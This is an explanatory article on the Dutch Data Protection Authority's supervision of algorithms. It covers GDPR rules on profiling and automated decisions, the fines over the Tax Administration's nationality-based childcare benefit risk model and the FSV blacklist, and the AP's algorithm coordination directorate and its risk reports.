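# The Dutch Data Protection Authority as supervisor of algorithms and AI

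## The authority, its powers over algorithms, and the childcare benefits scandal

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), based in The Hague, is the data protection authority of the Netherlands. It checks whether companies and public bodies handle personal data lawfully, chiefly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 25 May 2018. It has also become the main Dutch supervisor of algorithms. In 2021 it fined the Minister of Finance for discriminatory data processing in childcare benefits, in 2023 it began coordinating the supervision of algorithms, and in April 2026 the government proposed that it supervise compliance with most of the EU's AI Act. Its existing power to give orders and impose fines comes mainly from the GDPR, which regulates personal data rather than algorithms.

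### The authority

The AP is an independent public body, and no minister can instruct it in a case. This independence is important when the offender is a minister. The cabinet does have a say in who leads the AP. According to Dutch News' *Big tech lawyer to chair Dutch privacy watchdog AP* (2026), the cabinet approved the current chair, Geert Potjewijd, on the recommendation of the state secretary for justice and security, for a five-year term renewable once. Potjewijd took over on 1 August 2026 from Aleid Wolfsen, who had led the AP for ten years. Monique Verdier is deputy chair. The choice of Potjewijd drew attention because he had spent 27 years at a corporate law firm, where his clients included TikTok and Uber. The day before he started, Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom asked him in *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026) to put more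 effort into enforcement, and pointed to the government's regular use of experimental profiling.

Before 2016 the authority was called the College bescherming persoonsgegevens (CBP) and supervised an older Dutch privacy act, which the GDPR has since replaced. It received its new name and the power to fine unlawful processing on 1 January 2016. The AP regards itself as the same body. In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), its decision to fine the Minister of Finance, it refers to advice the CBP gave in 2012 as its own.

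Much of the authority's daily work has little to do with algorithms. It received over 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, 75 per cent more than the year before, as Van Trigt (2026) reported in *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ontvangt veel klachten over camera's*. The largest group by far was about people's rights over their own data, especially the rights to see it and to have it deleted.

### How a privacy law reaches an algorithm

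The GDPR regulates the "processing" of personal data, which covers nearly everything an organisation can do with information about an identifiable person, such as collecting it or using it to score that person. An algorithm that sorts people therefore falls under the law whether it is a neural network or a simple set of if-then rules.

Any processing needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, and a public body will usually rely on the one for processing that is necessary for a public task. As the AP explains in the 2021 decision, necessity requires both proportionality, meaning that the intrusion is not excessive for its purpose, and subsidiarity, meaning that no less intrusive means are reasonably available. The organisation has to pass both tests for each use of the data. For example, the office that pays childcare benefit may look at an applicant's nationality because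 a foreigner has to be lawfully resident to qualify, but that does not entitle it to use nationality to estimate who might be cheating.

Article 5 adds that processing must be fair. The AP reads fairness as including respect for fundamental rights, among them the ban on discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. This reading is important because it allows a privacy regulator to condemn an algorithm as discriminatory. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in The Netherlands* explains that the courts and the Human Rights Institute enforce the general Dutch equal treatment act. The AP finds discrimination, whether or not it was intended, when four conditions are met: the cases are comparable in the relevant respects, the organisation has distinguished between them, the distinction has led to a disadvantage, and there is no reasonable and objective justification for it.

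Sorting people by algorithm is often profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or behaviour. The AP explained the term most fully in the *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), advice that the state secretary for tax had requested. Whether a selection counts as profiling depends on its purpose. If a computer picks out claims above a certain amount because the law sets a different rate for them, it is applying a rule to a fact, which is not profiling. Picking out the same claims because people who claim that much tend to make mistakes is profiling. A model that marks 1 per cent of applications as risky also profiles the other 99 per cent, because it gives them a low-risk profile.

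Profiling is legal in itself, but the organisation must first examine the risks in a data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 requires for processing that is likely to pose a high risk. The AP holds that automated decision-making almost always requires an assessment, and that the assessment must also cover the special rules for automated decisions.

### Automated decisions and the human in between

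Those special rules are in Article 22, which gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law allows the decision and contains suitable safeguards.

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely consumers are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks. A woman failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her, and she asked what data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and the broad method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the banks made the actual decisions.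 The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint.

The Court held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It disagreed with SCHUFA and ruled that the score itself met all three conditions, because the German court had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not owe the woman the extra information that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the bank, which would owe it, would generally not have it. The judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody invokes it. This helps regulators, because the people affected by a hidden score are the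 least likely to complain.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. SCHUFA makes it much harder for an organisation to avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. In a March 2025 letter to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the government accepted that a decision can fall under Article 22 even when a human formally takes it, if the outcome depends mainly on the automated score. The Court set no percentage, so an organisation cannot be sure of avoiding the article by having employees reject a certain share of the automated results.

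A decision falls outside Article 22 if it involves meaningful human intervention, which means review by a person who can actually change the outcome. According to the AP's 2024 advice, the official must understand how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision well enough to judge whether the selection was right in the case at hand. The AP followed this with practical guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises the guidance as requiring the reviewer to consider all relevant factors, including those that the algorithm never received as input. An official who sees only the score and the data behind it can hardly do that.

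The harder word to interpret in Article 22 is "significantly". The AP thinks that having to send in extra documents, undergoing a foreseeable routine check, or facing a higher chance that real errors come to light does not normally affect a person significantly. An unannounced home visit would count if the computer's selection were the only reason for it, and so would a risk label that is shared with other agencies or that works against a person for years. The AP bases this partly on rulings of the Amsterdam court of appeal about drivers for the ride-hailing firms Ola and Uber, where automated decisions repeatedly reduced the drivers' income.

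The Dutch act that implements the GDPR lets public bodies make automated decisions, except those based on profiling, and leaves each body to arrange its own safeguards. The AP considers the provision on safeguards invalid under EU law, because a statutory safeguard is meant to bind the body that might do harm. The safeguards must therefore come from other legislation. The General Administrative Law Act is often enough, because it requires public bodies to give reasons and allow objections, but each body has to check this for each system.

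The advice applies this to tax returns. A computer scores each return and sends some to an official. Article 22 does not in principle apply to those, provided the official's review is meaningful. The rest receive an automatic assessment, which has legal effect. The AP still allows this, reasoning that the amount follows from the tax rules and has no substantive connection with the profile. This is the least convincing step in the argument, since a return skips human review only because a profile marked it as low-risk. In the argument's favour, the profile does not change what the taxpayer owes.

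In *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), sent to the Tax Administration, the AP turned its advice into conditions for using automated risk selection without a specific statute. A body using it must have examined and addressed the risk of discrimination beforehand, and must keep checking for it. The selection may lead to significant effects only after meaningful human intervention, and may not automatically cause other significant effects. The people concerned must be able to find out about the selection.

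### What the AP can do, and what escapes it

Article 58 of the GDPR gives the AP investigative and corrective powers. It can demand information, enter premises and access the data an organisation processes. If it finds a breach, it can reprimand the organisation, order it to make its processing comply with the law, or restrict or ban the processing. A ban is potentially the strongest measure against a harmful algorithm because it stops the system, which a fine does not do unless an order accompanies it.

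The maximum fine for violating the basic principles or people's rights, including lawful basis, fairness and Article 22, is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For failing to carry out an impact assessment it is half that, €10 million or 2 per cent. Because of the percentages, large companies can be fined much more than these fixed amounts. The AP's highest fine so far was €290 million, imposed on Uber in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States. A ministry has no turnover, so the most it can be fined is €20 million, and in practice the AP has stayed far below that limit. Under the fining rules it adopted in 2019, the AP normally set fines of between €300,000 and €750,000 for processing without a lawful basis, though it could move to the next category if that range did not allow a fitting punishment.

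Several kinds of algorithm fall outside these powers. The GDPR does not cover a system that processes no personal data, such as software that forecasts electricity demand or plans bridge maintenance, even if it fails badly. It may also not cover a model that ranks neighbourhoods from anonymous statistics, until someone uses the ranking to single out a resident. Police and prosecutors work under separate data protection acts, which contain a similar ban on automated decisions. Most organisations do not need the AP's permission before they start using an algorithm. They must consult the AP only if their own impact assessment shows a high risk that they cannot reduce.

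The AP also does not judge whether a law is too harsh. In its 2024 advice, it observed that a correct and intended legal consequence, which applies to everyone in the same situation, will not readily count as "significantly affecting" someone. Such consequences caused a large part of the damage in the childcare benefits scandal.

### The childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim childcare benefit, which covers a large share of the cost of registered childcare. During the years of the scandal, the Benefits office (Toeslagen), part of the Tax Administration, paid it in advance based on estimates and settled the difference afterwards. Parents could rarely refuse to deal with the office, since most could not afford childcare without the benefit.

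In 2013 a benefit fraud involving Bulgarian migrants made headlines, and politicians pressed for tougher controls. The tax office then treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often on weak grounds such as a missing signature, an incomplete contract with a childminder, or incomplete proof that they had paid their own share of the costs. Some had only used a childminding agency that the office suspected.

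The office then reclaimed the benefit for the whole year, so a parent who could not account for a few hundred euros might have to repay many thousands. The Council of State, the highest court in benefit cases, upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. If the office concluded that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, it also refused the usual payment plan. Some households had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and many spent years in serious financial trouble.

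In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its findings in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). Prime Minister Mark Rutte's third cabinet resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021. Estimates at the time put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but the compensation scheme has since recognised more than 40,000.

Most of the financial ruin came from the recovery rules, which would have hit parents just as hard however the office had chosen its suspects. The data processing did a different kind of harm, because it helped determine who came under suspicion, and the office used nationality in doing so. The two groups of victims overlap only in part. The AP thought it likely that the unlawful handling of nationality had affected hundreds of thousands of people and possibly more than a million, far more than ever faced ruinous repayments. The office selected applications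 for manual checks with a self-learning algorithm, the risk classification model. It passed on only the 100 highest-scoring applications each month, or roughly 3,100 over the 31 months in which the AP established that it used nationality. Most of the parents in the scandal must therefore have come to the office's attention in some other way.

The AP could rule only on the data processing. It took the repayments into account when judging how serious the breaches were, because the needless use of nationality had raised people's risk of a false accusation and the recovery rules had made such an accusation financially ruinous. But it was up to Parliament and the Council of State to decide whether the state could reclaim a full year's benefit over a missing receipt, and the AP had no power to return money to anyone.

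## The 2021 fine on the Tax Administration and what followed

On 25 November 2021 the AP fined the Minister of Finance a total of €2.75 million, and it made the decision public on 7 December. The Benefits office had unlawfully kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens on file, used foreign nationality as a risk indicator in its risk classification model, and searched by nationality for organised fraud. The minister had accepted all the findings more than a year earlier, so the AP could base the decision on its investigation report of July 2020 without proving the facts again.

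### Second nationalities on file

A Dutch citizen has the same right to childcare benefit with or without a second nationality, so the Benefits office did not need this information. It had the data because it used to receive them from the municipal registers. The national population register stopped recording second nationalities for new entries in January 2014 and stopped supplying them to the Tax Administration a year later. The Tax Administration cleared them from its central database in July 2015, but the Benefits office did not begin deleting them from its own system until the summer of 2019. It finished on 30 June 2020.

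On 25 May 2018 that system listed 1.4 million people with dual nationality. The Tax Administration could not work out how many of them were Dutch and had applied for childcare benefit, so nobody knows how many people this breach affected. The AP ruled the storage unlawful because it was unnecessary, but did not call it discriminatory. It also held against the office that the AP's predecessor had advised the government as early as 2012 to stop recording these nationalities.

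### The indicator in the risk classification model

The Benefits office introduced the risk classification model in 2013. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to Parliament about the fine, the developers built it from risk indicators and examples of correct and incorrect applications. The indicators had no fixed weights.

The model used dozens of indicators, including the number of children in the family. Each month it used them to estimate how likely each application was to contain an error. An official reviewed the draft decisions on the 100 highest-scoring applications before the office issued them.

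From March 2016 or earlier until October 2018, one of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it treated people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. In combination with other indicators, foreign nationality could raise an application's score and help put it in the top 100. The office had added the indicator because of what it found in earlier checks.

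The AP applied its four-part discrimination test. Dutch and foreign applicants were comparable, since both can have a right to the benefit. The model distinguished between them and put foreign applicants at a disadvantage by giving them a higher chance of a manual check. On justification, the AP did not object to the aim of selecting the applications most likely to contain errors, but it considered the indicator a disproportionate means. Whether a foreigner has a right to childcare benefit depends on registration or lawful residence, and the indicator took neither into account.

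The AP described a more accurate indicator, which asks whether the applicant has one of the following:

- Dutch nationality
- the nationality of another EU country and registration in a Dutch municipality
- a non-EU nationality and a valid residence permit

With this indicator, a Polish mother registered in Rotterdam would have counted the same as a Dutch mother. Because a less intrusive option existed, the original indicator also failed the necessity test and had no lawful basis.

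The weak point in this reasoning is that the AP's alternative indicator tests whether someone is entitled to the benefit, whereas the office wanted to predict errors. An office with good evidence that foreign applicants made more mistakes could have replied that the alternative did not serve that purpose. The minister could not argue this, having conceded that the office's own indicator had no proper or objective basis. The case therefore does not settle whether strong statistical evidence could ever justify such an indicator.

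The official's review did not make the model's use of nationality lawful either, because nationality had already helped to select the applications for review. The AP based the fine on unlawful and unfair processing, not on Article 22's ban on fully automated decisions.

### Searches for organised fraud

From July 2013 the office regularly counted applications by nationality without any specific suspicion. Unusual activity within one nationality could, along with other factors, lead the office to investigate the people concerned further. The AP thought the office should have looked at a nationality only when it had concrete reasons.

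The office also retrieved people's nationality when it followed up a sign of fraud, such as a childminder's implausible hours or several applicants logging in from the same IP address in quick succession. Between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019 it ran 213 such queries, all of which asked for nationality. It reasoned that a group of people with the same nationality might point to organised abuse. The AP found nothing in the queries or the resulting internal reports to support this, and the Tax Administration admitted during the investigation that the office had gone too far in fighting fraud.

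The office went further in two searches in 2014. After a sign of fraud, it retrieved data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, and on everyone with Bulgarian nationality who had applied between June 2013 and January 2014. It found 6,074 Ghanaian and 363 Bulgarian applicants for childcare benefit. The model counted a parent with both Dutch and Ghanaian nationality as Dutch, but this search counted the same parent as Ghanaian. Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, only very weighty reasons can justify singling people out purely by nationality, and the office had no such reasons.

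### How the AP calculated the fine

Processing without a lawful basis falls into category III of the AP's fining rules, where the starting point is €525,000 and the maximum is €750,000. The AP raised all three fines to the maximum. It considered nationality sensitive information and noted that parents depended on the office. The breaches were also systematic and lasted for years, and the Tax Administration had not cooperated properly with the investigation.

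The AP decided that even €750,000 was too low for the indicator and the fraud searches, because a public body had discriminated against many citizens. It moved these two breaches to category IV and imposed that category's maximum fine of €1 million for each. It did not add separate fines for the discrimination, since that would have punished the same facts twice.

| Use of nationality | Period that counted | Discriminatory | Fine |
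|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping second nationalities | January 2016 to June 2020 | No | €750,000 |
| Indicator in the model | March 2016 to October 2018 | Yes | €1,000,000 |
| Fraud searches | January 2016 to February 2019 | Yes | €1,000,000 |

The AP counted only conduct from 1 January 2016 onward because it had no power to fine these breaches before then. It therefore could not fine the earlier searches on all Ghanaian and Bulgarian applicants, the clearest discrimination in the case.

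### The delay, and the point of fining a ministry

The AP received a tip about dual nationality in April 2017 and imposed the fine more than four and a half years later. It blamed the Tax Administration for part of the delay. On 18 July 2017 the director-general of the Tax Administration told the AP that the Benefits office held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select them for extra checks. The head of the Benefits office corrected these statements only in April 2019. That summer the Tax Administration obtained three extensions on a request for information and still did not answer, so the AP had to issue a formal demand in September.

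The false statements affected the schedule of the investigation and also meant that the indicator stayed in the model for another 15 months after July 2017. During that time, the model selected about 1,500 applications.

The obstruction convincingly explains much of the delay, but not all of it. The AP could have inspected the office's systems itself, yet the correction came from the office. After the minister accepted the findings in September 2020, the AP took another 14 months to impose the fine, although it had planned to announce a sanction that autumn. A spokesman told Computable, a Dutch IT news site, that this plan had been "very optimistic" and that the AP did not have enough staff.

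Another criticism is that a fine on a ministry only moves money within the state. The AP passed the claim to the Centraal Justitieel Incassobureau, the state agency that collects fines, and the parents received none of the money. A fined company has less left for its owners, but when a ministry is fined, taxpayers bear the cost and the minister loses nothing personally, however large the fine.

One argument for the fine is that it is also a formal finding of guilt that the government has to answer for in Parliament. State secretary Alexandra van Huffelen called it very painful in the Ministerie van Financiën's letter, apologised again to the parents, and promised not to contest it. The AP could also do little else by then. It had previously banned the Tax Administration from using people's citizen service numbers in their VAT numbers, effective January 2020. But all three uses of nationality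 had ended by June 2020, so there was nothing left to ban in November 2021. A faster investigation could have stopped them, so the delay is the more serious of the two criticisms.

### What the Benefits office changed

The Benefits office removed the nationality indicator in October 2018 and stopped using the whole model in July 2020. These changes came during the investigation, before the fine.

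According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the office then developed a replacement that has no variable weights and does not learn from past applications. It is supposed to point officials to a specific possible error, which they can explain to the applicant. The office tested it on 500 housing benefit applications in 2021.

The office, now separate from the tax service, has since drawn criticism over another algorithm. Since 2022 it has used *Persoonlijk begeleiden* ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them help in time. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of whom the office had found through the algorithm. But in May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that the office could use what parents said in these conversations for fraud control, because staff who look for abuse could read the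 notes. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported on 5 December 2026 that the office was still using the algorithm and had not registered it, so citizens cannot check how it works. The algorithm has a much better purpose than the old model, but parents risk having the information they give to get help used against them later.

### The FSV blacklist and RAM

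Five months after the first fine, the AP fined the minister again, over the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). This was a blacklist on which the Tax Administration recorded proven and suspected fraud from November 2013 to February 2020. Officials consulted it when they assessed tax returns and benefit applications and when they built risk models. In its decision of 7 April 2022, the AP counted over 540,000 entries on more than 270,000 people, including hundreds of children.

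Staff could label someone a fraudster without a proper investigation, and if an investigation cleared the person, they often did not record that. The Tax Administration automatically refused people on the list a personal payment plan for benefit debts. It did not tell them they were listed, even when they asked to see their data, so they could not defend themselves. The AP also pointed to internal documents in which staff treated foreign nationality as a reason for further investigation. Staff also treated gifts to mosques and high deductions for medicines by people whose surnames ended in "-ić" as warning signs.

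The second fine was €3.7 million and had six parts. The largest was €1 million for processing data without a legal basis. The others covered vague purposes, inaccurate data, keeping data too long, poor security, and asking the data protection officer for advice more than a year late. The AP treated the 2021 fine as an earlier breach. Because of this and the serious consequences for citizens, it punished the missing legal basis under category IV, which raised the maximum from €750,000 to €1 million. The first fine therefore increased the second by at most €250,000, which is hardly a deterrent for a ministry. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), state secretary Marnix van Rij accepted the fine as painful but understandable.

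The Tax Administration concluded in January 2019 that FSV violated the GDPR but kept using it for another 13 months, which shows how little an internal warning could achieve. The Tax Administration shut the system down 21 months before the AP imposed the 2021 fine, so FSV is not evidence that the fine failed.

Some people are still trying to find out whether they were on such a list. On 30 September 2026 the Council of State ruled that the Minister of Finance must decide again on a request from two citizens, partly because he had not searched the Tax Administration's "data vault" and other restricted digital environments (Raad van State, *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek*, 2026).

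The AP later investigated the Risico Analyse Model (RAM), a Tax Administration database with tax data on citizens and companies, and six similar systems. It sent its report to the ministry on 9 July 2025, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Beleidsreactie rapport AP RAM* (2025). Relying on an earlier study of RAM that the consultancy KPMG did for the government, the AP concluded that the Tax Administration had unlawfully processed personal data in RAM, including criminal records and especially sensitive data. The report came more than three years after the FSV fine, so the two fines had not exposed all of the Tax Administration's unlawful databases.

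### Closer supervision since 2024

In April 2024 the AP placed the Tax Administration under intensified supervision. Its letter *Opdracht ter verbetering van de privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2024) instructed the Tax Administration to improve its privacy organisation and gave the aim as a lasting improvement in how it protects personal data. A fine, by contrast, punishes a single past breach. The AP then examined the Tax Administration's records of its data processing in *Verwerkingsregisters AVG en Wpg van Belastingdienst* (2025) and software developed locally within the service in *Onderzoek naar lokaal ontwikkelde applicaties bij de Belastingdienst* (2026).

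In March 2025 the AP asked the Tax Administration about the tools it uses to automatically select people or companies for checks. There turned out to be more than 100. For over half of them, the Tax Administration either based the selection criteria on general experience or had not documented the reasons for them. It did not seem to check regularly for discrimination, and for some tools it did not know whether a human was involved. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), sent that August, the AP urgently requested a plan by 1 December for testing all of these tools.

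These answers are the best evidence that the underlying problem continued after the fine. The Benefits office had also added its nationality indicator based on earlier experience, which the minister later admitted was not a proper justification. Experience is a legitimate source of ideas about where errors occur, but past checks may themselves have focused on certain groups, and an organisation that has not recorded its reasons cannot show that a criterion is fair.

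To test whether a selection tool discriminates by picking people of a certain ethnic origin or religion too often, the Tax Administration needs data that the GDPR gives extra protection. In September 2026 the AP allowed it to use such data for these tests if it already held the data lawfully and their use was strictly necessary, as Monterie (2026) reported in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*. The permission is temporary, and the Tax Administration has to look for a permanent solution, possibly through experimental legislation. It may not correct a bias by simply adding the sensitive characteristic to the tool and giving it a weight. The AP also warned that correcting a bias can make a tool less accurate.

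On 11 November 2026 the government sent Parliament the AP's assessment of the period from 2024 to mid-2026. Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that the AP examined 12 aspects of data protection and that the Tax Administration fell short on 10. The Tax Administration could not demonstrate meaningful human intervention where algorithms contribute to decisions, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection. It also did not keep sufficient records of who viewed which data, and too many employees had access to some systems. The AP had found similar security failings at the Tax Administration's data analytics department in 2018, and again in FSV.

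The finding about human intervention is partly about evidence. An official may well have reviewed a case properly without leaving a record, but the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Without a record, a citizen who suspects that a computer really made the decision also has no way of checking.

Nieuws.nl's *Fiscus stopt met BSN in betalingen, zegt AP* (2026) reports that the Tax Administration agreed, at the AP's request, to replace citizen service numbers in payments with random numbers by the end of 2026. The AP acknowledges that the Tax Administration is improving, but considers the pace too slow and wants it to invest more. In the cover letter, *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026), the government called the assessment sharp and said it valued it highly. The Tax Administration told the ANP news agency that it was not satisfied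 with the results either and was looking for improvements it could make sooner. It expects to need several more years to get data protection in order everywhere.

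## The algorithm coordination directorate and its risk reports

The childcare benefits scandal led to demands in Parliament for a supervisor to oversee all algorithms, including those that process no personal data. In their agreement of January 2022, the parties of Rutte's fourth cabinet decided to place this supervisor inside the AP. It became the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (DCA), which started work in January 2023. The DCA coordinates the work of other supervisors and reports on risks, but it received no power of its own to investigate or fine anyone. Its main product is the RAN, a twice-yearly report on AI and algorithms in the Netherlands.

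### From coalition agreement to department

The Interior Ministry hired the consultancy Privacy Company to work out what the new supervisor could do. Nas and Ouburg (2022), in *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht*, described four scenarios for the first year:

- helping existing supervisors work together
- opening a desk for questions, complaints and tips
- improving the skills of supervisors' staff
- sharing knowledge with the public, for instance through a database of Dutch cases

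Nas and Ouburg counted at least 22 supervisors that already dealt with algorithms in some way. Their oversight sometimes overlapped or left gaps, and they often knew too little about how algorithms work. Nas and Ouburg therefore considered cooperation and support for the existing supervisors essential in every scenario. They also assumed that the new supervisor would refer complaints to others instead of handling them.

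The DCA was to receive €1 million in 2023, €2 million in 2024, €3 million in 2025 and €3.6 million a year from 2026. In the study, the consultants estimated that €1 million would pay for only about 6.5 full-time staff, and they did not expect visibly better supervision in the first year. Most of the more ambitious plans for later years also required policy rules or new legislation.

The government chose tasks close to the first scenario. Computable reported that the DCA started with 15 staff and that critics called its budget a drop in the ocean. Wolfsen, then chair of the AP, said at the launch that the authority as a whole was still badly understaffed. He had earlier asked for €100 million a year for the AP. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the AP will have €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026. The DCA's €3.6 million is about 6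 per cent of the AP's 2026 total.

The AP also received €2.61 million a year from 2023 to enforce the GDPR more strictly when public bodies use algorithms. In the first year, this was more than twice the DCA's budget. When the AP orders an organisation to stop using an algorithm, it relies on the GDPR, not on its coordinating role.

The funding arrangement is slightly awkward for an independent authority. The Justice Ministry funds the DCA, but the Interior Ministry commissions its work and sets the policy priorities. The Interior Ministry also runs the public register of government algorithms, which the AP has repeatedly criticised in the RAN. The criticism has not become milder, so there is little sign that the arrangement has silenced the AP.

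### Three tasks and no final say

The DCA's first task is to spot risks that occur in several sectors and tell other supervisors and ministries about them. For example, a hospital, a bank and a municipality may buy similar software and face the same problem without their supervisors knowing that the problem is shared.

The second task is to bring the supervisors together. In 2023, the platform where the AP cooperates with the supervisors of consumer markets, financial markets and the media added a part for algorithms and AI, which other supervisors could join.

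The third task is to agree on a common explanation of the rules, so that supervisors do not each tell organisations something different. The AP now gives much of this guidance with the EU's AI Act in mind. Its second guide to AI literacy, *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025), explains how organisations can make sure that their staff understand the AI they work with, as the act requires. *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the AP urged certain organisations to prepare for a test that, from December 2027, they will have to carry out before using high-risk AI.

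Parliament soon asked whether the AP could overrule other supervisors on algorithms. Van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, replied in a letter of 24 May 2023 that it could not, and that each supervisor decides how to use its own powers (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2023). If a healthcare algorithm processes personal data, both the AP and the health inspectorate may be able to act, and they have to agree who does what.

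A good argument for this arrangement is that the central bank knows more than the AP about models that detect money laundering. The financial supervisors had also told van Huffelen in March that they already had considerable experience with algorithms. The drawback is that nobody can settle a disagreement between supervisors. Two supervisors may each wait for the other to act, or give an organisation conflicting advice, and the DCA can only try to persuade them.

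In a paper of 22 June 2023, written at the AP's request, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom argued that the DCA could hardly be called an algorithm supervisor, since it had no additional powers and citizens could not turn to it. The group asked for a supervisor that people harmed by algorithms can approach, enforced transparency, and active supervision that holds offenders to account. It pointed out that some organisations knew their systems discriminated and used them anyway. The Foreign Ministry, for instance, had ignored its own data protection officer's criticism of an algorithm for visa applications.

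The government's plans for 2024 only partly met the first request. In a second *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), dated 21 December, van Huffelen confirmed that the DCA's budget would double but kept its three tasks. She added some activities, including a system for supervisors to pass on warning signs early and accessible information for people whom algorithms might harm. The DCA would also list the existing places to complain and check whether citizens could find them. It would not open its own complaints desk, because experts had warned of a "jungle" of desks and people often do not know that an algorithm caused their problem.

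That last point is true, but it also supports having a single desk, because someone who does not know what went wrong cannot be expected to choose between more than 20 supervisors. Thousands of people complain to the AP about their personal data every year, but this does not help someone whose problem falls outside the GDPR.

The lack of power came up again in a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of Parliament. One MP observed that officials had often received warnings about harmful algorithms in time and ignored them. The MP preferred a strong, well-equipped AP with the power to overrule others. This is a serious objection to the DCA's design, which assumes that better information will lead to better decisions, because that did not happen with the FSV blacklist.

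### What goes into the RAN

The RAN covers algorithms that can affect individuals, groups or society as a whole. It makes no strict distinction between AI and simpler algorithms, because a few fixed rules can do as much harm as a neural network. It mostly leaves out algorithms that only serve as a safety component in a product or process.

For the second edition, *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands*, the AP drew on its own observations, analyses by other bodies and conversations with more than 100 Dutch and international organisations. The DCA also sent a survey to other supervisors. The AP warned that the picture was incomplete and might contain errors. It can demand documents when it investigates a possible breach of the GDPR, but for the RAN it depends largely on published information and what organisations are willing to share.

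The second edition sorts risks by cause and by impact. The cause may be deliberate abuse, poor design of a system or process, or an indirect effect such as a change in the labour market. The impact may be harm to people's rights and public values, or danger to life. A discriminatory benefits model belongs under poor design and harm to rights, while a terrorist's use of AI to develop a biological weapon belongs under abuse and danger to life. The classification makes it easier to compare different problems, but it does not measure how likely or serious they are.

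The AP's overall judgement is therefore an estimate. In the winter of 2023/24 it cautiously concluded that the risks had grown over the previous year, mainly because organisations were adopting generative AI faster than they were learning to control it. It cited an OECD monitor in which the number of AI incidents had risen more than tenfold in a year. However, the monitor counts incidents in news articles, and the AP acknowledged that growing attention to generative AI probably explained part of the rise. It also cited a KPMG survey in which 26 per cent of Dutch people thought algorithms were bad for society and 22 per cent thought they were good, though public opinion is weak evidence of actual harm.

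### The editions

In the first edition, *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (July 2023), the AP found that organisations too often treated their algorithms as a purely internal matter. It gave the example of the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which the police used nationwide while publishing only limited and outdated technical information about it. Without an overview of the algorithms in use, the AP could not tell which were most worrying. It recommended requiring public bodies to register their algorithms, with a deadline for the high-risk ones.

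The second edition's main message was that control was not keeping up with innovation. The AP recommended a national "master plan" covering human control, secure systems, well-run organisations, national infrastructure and international standards. It also found that few supervisors received complaints or other signals from citizens about algorithms. This supports Bits of Freedom's point about access, although the AP suggested other causes, such as organisations' lack of openness and the absence of a duty to report incidents.

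The third edition, *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024), contains a chapter on random sampling as a check on systems that profile and select people. Suppose a municipality checks 500 benefit files chosen by a model and finds errors in 100 of them. To judge the model, the municipality also needs to know how common errors are in general, so it checks another 500 files chosen at random. If 100 of these also contain errors, the model is no better than random selection, but if only 25 do, it is better at finding errors, though it may still treat some groups unfairly.

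A random sample also helps to prevent a model from reinforcing its own bias. An organisation that checks only the people its model selects will find errors only among them, and may then use those results to justify selecting similar people again, much as the Benefits office relied on earlier checks when it added its nationality indicator. Random sampling subjects people to checks without any suspicion, and a small sample provides little information about a small group, but few other methods reveal what a model misses.

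The same edition examined how well local councils can control the algorithms their municipalities use. The AP (2025) built on this research in a position paper for Parliament. Public bodies often have some freedom in applying a rule, and algorithms increasingly shape how they use that freedom. The unelected developers of these algorithms therefore help decide how a rule works in practice.

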